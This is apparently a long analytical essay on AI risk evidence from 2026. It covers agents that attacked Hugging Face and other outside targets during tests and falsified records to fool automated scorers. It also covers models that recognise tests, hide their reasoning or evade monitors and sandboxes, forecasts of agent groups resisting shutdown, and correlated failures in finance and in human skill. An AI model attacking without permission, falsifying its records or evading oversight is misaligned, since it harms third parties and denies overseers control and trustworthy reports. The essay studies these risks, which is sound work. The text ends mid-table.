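*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* reports that OpenAI had halted the tests on July 19, a day before it made the connection. By then the agents' main message board had existed for eleven days. The agents had moved much faster than the companies, with hundreds joining the attack within about a day.

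The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they note any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. They found no specific case of it lying to them but could not rule that out.

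Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and doubts that the next one will be as clear. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, fairly obvious tests of this. They were trying to fool the automated scorer and took little trouble to hide from people, though Cotra thinks they easily could have. Christiano gave a related reason in 2023 not to expect a steady progression from small misconduct to large. If developers punish every small offense they find, a system may stop offending, or it may learn to offend only when nobody is likely to notice. Either way, developers would stop seeing small offenses. But Christiano also expected that if these problems were real, experiments would show clear evidence of them in advance, which is a good reason to look for them in experiments rather than wait for accidents.

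Other companies have had incidents like OpenAI's. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes three Anthropic models that hacked into outside organizations during testing, and a similar case at Meta. Such cases still seem rare. When Anthropic searched its test transcripts for signs of internet access, a first scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. It might have behaved better if it had known this.

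### Knowing that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated that possibility after an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. During one such evaluation in late July, agents acted against real people and organizations without permission.

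eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the figures. There were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real-world harm, according to its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. At first the institute could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

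In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which researchers replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. These results count against the idea that the original incident was only a misunderstanding. They also mean that a model's correct answers to questions about harm are weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

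The same study found that newer Claude models attacked less, as we would expect if alignment improves from one generation to the next. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to measure. Suppose an old model attacks in 20% of runs and a new one in 5%. If the new model recognizes the test in three quarters of runs and never attacks in those, it attacks in 20% of the rest. It would then be no safer than the old model when it believed the situation was real.

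The figures in this example are invented. A model that mentions a test may have other reasons for behaving well. Researchers could learn more by comparing attack rates between runs where the model mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, though a model might recognize a test without saying so.

### What testing before release can catch

Developers can test for dangerous abilities and withhold a model that has them. This is the most practical answer to the argument because no one has to predict a system's aims. If the payments supplier finds that its new model can falsify records, the operator can restrict the model's permissions, whether or not the model would ever use that ability.

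Testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is, according to UK AISI, a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models in simulated work as coding assistants at an AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research, which Agent-4 carries out in *AI 2027*. They found no confirmed case. This is evidence in the models' favor, at least for the situations tested.

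OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of alignment tests stopping a release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had dropped plans to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

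OpenAI found a problem in its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in time and accepted a delay in a very competitive market. The committee in the race ending does the opposite. The Astra case shows that tests can catch some faults of this kind, but one success is weak evidence of how many they miss. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how often serious problems appear in models that have passed.

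At least one such danger has appeared, though it did not reach the public. Before using its Mythos Preview model widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behavior appeared only afterward, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks on connected systems were hard to reproduce in a short test. The institute concludes that control has to rest mainly on gradual release and continued monitoring. Anthropic found the behavior through monitoring, so the case supports gradual release and also shows the limits of the review.

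Monitoring may be getting harder, however. Today's models usually write out their reasoning as they work, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also instructed models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, enclosures meant to contain them. Recent models more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

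Those experiments measured what models can do when instructed, so they do not show that models hide their reasoning on their own. In the Hugging Face case, the agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but did not appear to try to alter their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could learn why the agents had joined the attack largely because they could read that reasoning. If a similar incident involved models that reason silently, investigators might know what the models did but have little idea why.

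Developers can use several kinds of test at once. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which compares such safeguards to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, argues that developers may be able to catch and fix misalignment (aims that differ from the intended ones) even without knowing how to prevent it. If four independent checks each caught 70% of misaligned models, only 0.8% would get past all four. But if one misaligned model in ten could recognize every kind of test and behave well in all of them, almost 11% would get through, and a fifth check of the same sort would barely lower that rate.

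### Whether alignment improves with capability

More capable models understand instructions better, so they should make fewer harmful mistakes from misunderstanding them. They can also help with safety research and supervising other models. If these benefits grow as fast as the dangers, an upgrade could make the payments network safer overall.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, the researcher Evan Hubinger describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. As the title indicates, he does not think this means the problem is solved for future models.

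Yudkowsky gives a reason why the improvement might not last. Training can correct a system's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions. But a wrong aim may still lead to the desired behavior in training, and then the results look the same as they would with the right aim. Yudkowsky therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good aims do.

This depends on how training shapes a model, which nobody understands well. A model that has learned a broad habit of honesty may apply it to tasks that weren't in its training, just as it applies its knowledge of grammar to new sentences. The replayed Mythos 5 tests don't fully support either side. The model often recognized that attacking was harmful, so its understanding had carried over to an unusual situation, but it still attacked. The newer models attacked less, which may mean that further training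 had begun to connect their understanding to their behavior.

In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and that it needs a broader approach to safety because of signs from upcoming models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that, after the July attack, researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

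### Where the evidence stops

Evidence from 2026 clearly supports the premise that more capable systems can do harm that weaker ones could not. The July agents did something together that they probably could not have done alone, and that earlier models had shown only on a small scale.

The evidence gives mixed support to the premise that earlier good behavior is no guide to what comes next. A clean record from a time when a system could not cause a harm cannot rule out that harm later. But the records of real models were not clean. Cheating on tests came before the Hugging Face attack, and alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The greatest uncertainty is about models that recognize tests, because their good results could come from having better aims or from getting better at recognizing tests.

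The claim that some of these harms cannot be undone is still an extrapolation. Hugging Face stopped the intruders, OpenAI halted its tests, and the British institute knows of no real-world harm from its incident. Cotra thinks that within about six months of the August investigation, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year. These are forecasts by well-informed people, and the later steps in Cotra's account have no precedent. The claim would have much stronger support if a group of agents kept running after its developer discovered it and tried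 to shut it down.

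## Trust earned in calm conditions and failures that come together

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people at both companies still had working systems they could use to stop the agents. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a future in which nobody would have that advantage. In that future, people spend years finding and fixing the small failures of AI systems while relying on those systems for more and more. Eventually so many of the systems fail at once that society cannot recover.

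### From small failures to a large one

This argument appears in the second part of the essay, which begins with training. Developers try out a huge number of behaviors and keep whatever scores well. Some of these could amount to seeking influence for its own sake, as some companies pursue growth. A system that sought influence would score well too, because good scores bring it more work and more trust. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such a system. Many different aims could lead a system to seek influence, while the aim its developers intended is a narrower target. But developers change a system in small steps, and they might get its aims roughly right before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence by doing well in training.

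Once deployed, these systems are useful, but now and then one fails badly. Christiano's examples are an automated company that runs off with the money, and a law-enforcement system that seizes resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. People deal with each case as it comes. One premise of the argument is that their repairs remove the systems that misbehave openly and leave those that are behaving well for now. People who are good at fixing small failures may also never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to pay for a more thorough remedy.

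Meanwhile, society keeps relying more on automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. This happens only if nobody has kept enough other ways of doing the work, and Christiano thinks keeping them would take a deliberate and perhaps very expensive effort. Once society can no longer recover, a system that seeks influence may gain more from a general breakdown than from continuing to do its job.

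Christiano expects the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few AI systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Those failures change the conditions for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people make mistakes. Afterwards, people are left with powerful systems they cannot get rid of.

Some readers of the essay objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, and so would have reason to police one another. One compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. The world might not recover from that, but it is unlikely because the leaders have no good way to coordinate. Another reader replied that many of China's military commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination. A third complained that the essay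 does not explain which failures a society could recover from, or whether AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Influence-seeking systems are the most speculative part of the argument, and the cascade does not depend on them. Ordinary systems with ordinary faults can also fail together, and people might not anticipate it. Suppose ten banks each have a fraud filter that fails on one day in 1,000. If the filters fail independently, two or more fail on the same day about once in 60 years. If they all run on one supplier's model and fail whenever it does, all ten filters fail together about once every three years, even though each bank's own record is the same in both cases.

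Someone would have to compare the banks to notice the difference. But the shared model has a 69% chance of running for a whole year without failing, and a comparison during that year would show nothing. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar concern among the consortium's members, who come from financial firms, technology companies and universities. They expected trouble from a supplier's outage to spread within minutes, whereas related errors that build up slowly at many firms might become apparent only when someone compares the firms.

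### Wrong-way risk

The argument can be made more exactly in finance, because economists already have models of how investors behave when they fear a crisis. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) adapt one of these models to markets where some investors are AI systems. They also describe a problem that could arise before any crisis, which they call AI wrong-way risk.

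In finance, wrong-way risk means that exposure to a danger is greatest when the danger is most severe. For example, a bank might lend to a company and accept the company's own shares as security. If the company gets into trouble, the shares lose value just when the bank needs to sell them.

When an AI system does well on simple, repetitive work, a bank comes to trust it and gives it harder and harder tasks. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the observation that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. In *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a banking conference, Danielsson (2025) says that a bank's promise to always keep a person in charge of important decisions is usually not credible as long as AI brings large savings. A bank that keeps its promise may also be slower than its competitors.

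Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable in a financial crisis, when decisions are hardest. Danielsson counts about one crisis every 43 years, so AI has few examples to learn from. The underlying causes tend to recur: too much borrowing, a rush for cash, and uncertainty about who is in trouble. But the details differ each time. The course of a crisis also depends on how governments and central banks respond. They often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and may not know what they will do until the crisis happens.

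Average performance hides this weakness almost completely. Suppose an AI system makes the right choice in 99.9% of ordinary decisions but only half of crisis decisions, and one decision in 10,000 is made in a crisis. Its overall accuracy is 99.895%, so a bank that judged it by that average would probably give it a larger role.

Crises are rare for people too, which weakens this argument. Many of the staff who would take over from an AI system have never worked through a crisis, so the system should be compared with how they would perform under the same pressure. Danielsson and Uthemann also write that neural networks cannot learn what is missing from their data, which is probably too strong. Danielsson's own slides mention a Google AI system that spent two days on a problem about drug-resistant bacteria that researchers at Imperial College had worked on for years. It produced five valid hypotheses,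 one of them new. A model that can reason its way to a new hypothesis may cope with a new kind of crisis better than one that only matches patterns, though it would still have trouble predicting a decision that a central bank has not yet made.

### A model of a run

Danielsson and Uthemann's model covers a market just after a shock, when each investor chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or stay. The market's strength, θ (theta), is the share of investors who can run before it collapses. If θ is 0.3, the market survives when 25% of investors run but not when 35% do.

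An investor who runs and gets out has a payoff of 0. Staying costs c, for example in interest on a loan that finances the investment, and brings in b if there is no crisis. An investor who stays therefore gets b − c in a calm market and −c in a crisis. Staying is worthwhile on average if the probability of no crisis is higher than c/b. If staying costs 4 and brings in 10, that probability must be above 40%.

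Each investor has only an imperfect estimate of θ and runs if that estimate is below some cutoff. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely. The probability that the share is below θ is then θ. This investor is indifferent between running and staying when θ equals c/b, so there is a crisis whenever θ, the strength of the system, is below c/b, which is 0.4 in the example.

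So far everyone who tries to leave succeeds. Danielsson and Uthemann then suppose that AI investors always get out, because they are fast, while a human who tries to leave succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets the same payoff as someone who stayed. If m is the share of investors that are AI systems (the paper writes it as μ), a crisis occurs when θ is below

(c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who get out if everyone tries to. It includes all the AI investors, m, and a fraction p of the humans, who make up 1 − m. With c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.20 in a market without AI, 0.30 if half the investors are AI systems, and 0.40 if all of them are. The table compares the three markets at different strengths.

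| Strength of the system (θ) | No AI | Half AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | calm | calm | calm |
| 0.35 | calm | calm | crisis |
| 0.25 | calm | crisis | crisis |
| 0.15 | crisis | crisis | crisis |

The three markets look the same as long as the strength stays above 0.40. A regulator could watch AI's share rise from nothing to 100% over ten good years and see no change in the record, even though the market can now withstand much less. This is because, as with a capability-dependent danger, calm conditions do not test what has changed.

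The AI investors in this model make no mistakes. The threshold would also be 0.40 in a market made up entirely of people who could sell instantly. Testing each bank's AI system for errors would therefore miss the danger, which comes from how quickly everyone can sell.

Better information could also remove the warnings. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and investors' estimates of θ can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. When the true strength is 0.45, about 15% of investors run, and the market survives, but the episode may alarm regulators enough to act. If the estimates are off by at most 0.01, nobody runs at 0.45, so regulators get no warning. But if the strength then falls to 0.39, about 90% of investors run, compared with 45% when their information was poor. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to have this effect because it processes information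 better than people do, so it would reduce needless withdrawals from a sound market but make runs on a weak one more complete.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems often learn from the same data and have similar designs. When investors rely mostly on the same public information, the model can have more than one outcome at the same strength. Investors all stay or all run, depending on what they expect the others to do. This can happen without the systems communicating. The paper cites an experiment in which simple learning programs in a simulated market learned to set prices as a cartel would, using only the prices they could all observe.

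Experience will not quickly show whether AI has made real crises more likely. If crises come once in 43 years on average, there is a 79% chance that any ten years will be free of them. If AI had doubled their frequency, the chance would still be 62%. Someone who started out thinking that a doubling and no change were equally likely would still put the probability of a doubling at 44% after ten years without a crisis.

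The values of c/b and p used here are only illustrations, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate them for a real market. The formula also takes the strength of the system as given, but AI could change it. An AI investor that judges a shock to be manageable will stay, and may buy what others are selling in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this to make markets steadier from day to day. If AI raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 but also added 0.15 to the strength of the system at all times, crises would become rarer. They think the opposite is more likely for extreme events, but this is a judgment about how real markets work, which the formula does not prove.

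### How much British finance shares

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial markets regulator, published a new edition of their AI survey on October 26, 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey puts the share of firms using AI at 86%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers are involved in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms.

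Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story. In the previous edition, summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the top three held 73% of cloud provision, 44% of models and 33% of data. The two editions may not have counted in the same way, so the small rise for cloud services is weak evidence that concentration increased. The 2024 figures suggest firms had more choice of models than of the computers to run them on.

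Shared suppliers are more dangerous if nobody checks them independently. Only 24% of the firms in the 2026 survey said they understood their outside AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. If a supplier is wrong about its model, most of its customers will probably make the same mistake at the same time. These figures are limited too, since only about 100 firms completed the whole survey and they were describing themselves.

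Other answers in the survey are more reassuring. Although 80% of firms use AI agents, only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expect to let agents carry out trades within a year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. If m in the run model counts only AI systems that decide trades on their own, it is still small. British firms seem to share suppliers far more than they share automatic decisions, so a simultaneous outage is a more immediate concern for them than an AI-driven run.

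The Bank of England's assessment changed during 2026. In April, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In a speech in Portugal, reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she argued that financial regulation might have to change as AI agents become more capable.

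By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks from AI as a more prominent threat to financial stability. It links this to common technologies and suppliers that tie firms more closely together, and adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when many agents at different firms react to similar information.

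The November report also gives evidence on the other side. The British financial system remained resilient in 2026, even though war in the Middle East, rising interest rates and large swings in the share prices of AI companies all disturbed markets. These shocks tested the system as it stood, but they did little to test autonomous agents, because firms had given them so little to decide.

### What could keep failures apart

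Regulators already have one defense against fast selling, the circuit breaker, which halts trading on an exchange when prices fall too quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that circuit breakers have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, in which simple programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Such programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a correlated failure in which many of them withdrew from the American stock market at the same time. Most prices recovered the same day, and no lasting crisis followed.

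In the run model, a trading halt lowers the chance that AI investors get out. If a halt cut that chance to the human level of 0.5, the threshold in the all-AI market would drop from 0.40 to 0.20, the same as in the market without AI. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts will continue to work so well. A more capable system could anticipate a halt and sell before it starts, or sell in another market that is still open.

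They prefer emergency support that a central bank commits to in advance and that starts automatically. Suppose the bank has promised to buy an asset as soon as its price falls from 100 to 85. A strategy that makes money only if the price falls to 70 is then pointless, so AI investors have no reason to converge on it. Cheap emergency loans could also help by lowering c, the cost of staying. Halving c would bring the threshold in the all-AI market back to 0.20.

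Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, but a committee may need days, and Danielsson and Uthemann think an AI-driven crisis could take minutes or hours. If support is promised in advance, investors may take bigger risks because they expect a rescue, and some may try to trigger it for profit. Danielsson thinks good design can keep these problems small.

Using more suppliers is the simplest defense against a shared fault. If the ten banks with fraud filters bought them from five suppliers instead of one, a faulty update would stop two banks, and the other eight could keep paying wages. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers have something in common. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that many financial firms buy their data from the same few companies, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, and that regulation also pushes firms toward the same data. According to the Bank of England's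 *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members thought related failures could occur within and between firms even where the AI models differ, for example because the systems are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

Changing suppliers may not be easy either. Consortium members surveyed their own professional network, and the results suggested that firms had few alternatives for models and computing. In addition to its resilience rules for financial firms, the British government can designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which puts them under direct oversight. It had designated none by April 2026, when Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament that it expected to make its first decisions that year, as The Star reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

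The most pressing open question is when AI traders would herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out, and the work could also look at giving trading agents objectives that take the public interest into account. Simulations would provide evidence without waiting decades for crises, but their results will depend on whether the simulated agents behave like those that firms eventually use.

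### Safety techniques with the same weakness

AI developers also hope that if one protection fails, another will hold. Engineers call this defense in depth and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether current alignment techniques would fail in the same circumstances.

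The risk depends greatly on whether failures are independent, as it does with tests before release. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in only one in 10 billion cases if the failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if the same conditions defeated them all.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way that companies already train their models. The model learns from people's ratings of its answers, or from another AI system's ratings, or from a supervisor less capable than itself. Dung and Mai find that five conditions could defeat all three:

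- Capability rises very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behavior.
- A narrow piece of later training, such as practice at writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

Combining these three techniques therefore adds less protection than one would expect from three. Using an AI system to rate answers also introduces another weakness, because the rater might collude with the model being trained.

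Other techniques fail for different reasons. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose a model that is faking good behavior, but the two debaters might collude. Representation engineering identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. It needs no judge or second system, but a model that learned early to deceive might fool it. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only one of the seven weaknesses these two techniques share is that good behavior may not carry over to new situations. That weakness threatens every technique they examined except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

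Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Another less exposed technique, having people break each difficult task into simpler parts for AI systems, requires a lot of human labor. A company that adopted either could fall behind its rivals. Competition therefore pushes all developers at once toward techniques without these drawbacks, and this shared incentive makes their models more likely to fail together.

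Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each technique from the published literature and did not measure how often techniques fail together. They also left out monitoring and pre-release testing, which could catch problems that training misses. Techniques that share a weakness do not always fail at the same time.

Dung and Mai see the most immediate opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. It is not yet clear that this is possible. As far as they know, nobody has built debate into the training of a leading general-purpose model, and debate would have to work alongside the methods that companies already use.

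Their argument also applies to the ten banks. If one of them buys a second supplier's model to check the first model's decisions, it should catch many ordinary errors, because the two models will often make different ones. But if both suppliers relied on the same cheap techniques, a condition that made one model untrustworthy could do the same to the other, and the models' agreement could hide the problem from the bank.

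## Human skill lost while results stay good

If both of a bank's models make the same mistake, the bank needs someone who can do the work well enough to notice it. People keep that ability by practicing, and they get less practice as the models improve. People can therefore lose the most skill in the work where AI has the best record.

### The operator kept for emergencies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task partly because people are slow and make mistakes. They rarely manage to automate all of it, so they keep an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. When the machine does fail, the operator needs the skill of someone who does the job every day, but has had little practice because the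 machine has been doing the job for years.

The cases that come back to the operator are also the hardest. Suppose the payments network had kept 20 of its 200 reviewers, who each used to decide 5,000 doubtful payments a year. The AI system now passes on only the 100 cases a year it cannot resolve, or five per reviewer. If a better model halves that number, the network's results improve, but the reviewers get half as much practice.

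Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant learned the work by hand, but their successors will not have. A plant's ten-year record of handling emergencies well may depend on people who are about to retire. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in operator training, which is hard to propose to a company that automated to save on staff.

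### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors' skill is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centers introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it only on certain dates. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5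 percentage points). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

In the later period, the detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%. Someone who looked only at that period would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points, but the rates with and without AI were both lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days and may have lost skill.

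But the 25.3% is also a reason for doubt, because an earlier trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so examinations with AI should have exceeded the original 28.4%. Something may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, such as loss of skill or a change in patients or workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

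A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not clearly better than the first. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but had no measurable lasting effect on their skill.

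Both studies' results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop. The trial was also too small to exclude a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

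There is less evidence covering several years. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. However, doctors may become more skilled over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. Sánchez's October 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the loss of unaided skill as a "signal" from a single study. The Norwegian trial, which the review did not appraise, further weakens the case for a lasting loss.

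### Students and pilots

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. The students, in about fifty classrooms, had four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In each session, they solved practice problems and then took an exam without help. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, another with a version designed to protect learning, and a third with only their notes and textbook.

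Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam. Those with the protective version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought that both chatbots had helped students learn. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that the students did not think they had learned less, though many had copied the chatbot's solutions.

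The students were assigned to their groups at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But it covers one school and a few sessions, and does not show how long the difference lasted. It is also evidence that the design of the tool matters. In a later trial described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, all the students had an AI tutor. Those who were given problems that an algorithm matched to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who followed a fixed sequence.

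Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

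Evidence about hand control is mixed. Replying to letters about their study, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. But if judgment fades faster than hand control, an employer could easily overlook the loss. A payments reviewer might remember every step of releasing a blocked transfer but no longer be able to tell which ones to release.

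### A model of skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to work out when a gradual loss of skill becomes a collapse. Their model has two changing quantities, each between 0 and 1. Human capability, H, is 1 when people are fully skilled. Delegation, D, is the share of tasks people give to AI. The AI's capability, K, is on the same scale as H and stays fixed.

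The equation for human capability is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side is the speed at which skill changes. The part before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its pace. People learn only from the work they still do (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more, and β sets its pace.

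The equation for delegation is

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H is positive) and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The rest of the equation describes social pressure, with people delegating more if others do. D̄ is the average delegation and δ is the strength of the pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

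If K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people are fully skilled and delegate nothing because they are better than the AI, and doing the work keeps them skilled. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything because the AI is far better than they are, so they never practice. A tipping point separates the two states. Two companies with the same AI system can end up in opposite states because one started with more skilled staff or delegated less.

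If K is 0.9, the skilled company works at a level of 1 and the other at 0.9. A customer might hardly notice the difference, but nobody at the other company could take over if the AI failed.

The first equation also shows what would happen if an employer fixed the share of work that goes to AI. With the paper's baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, skill would settle at these levels:

| Share of work delegated | Skill that people end up with |
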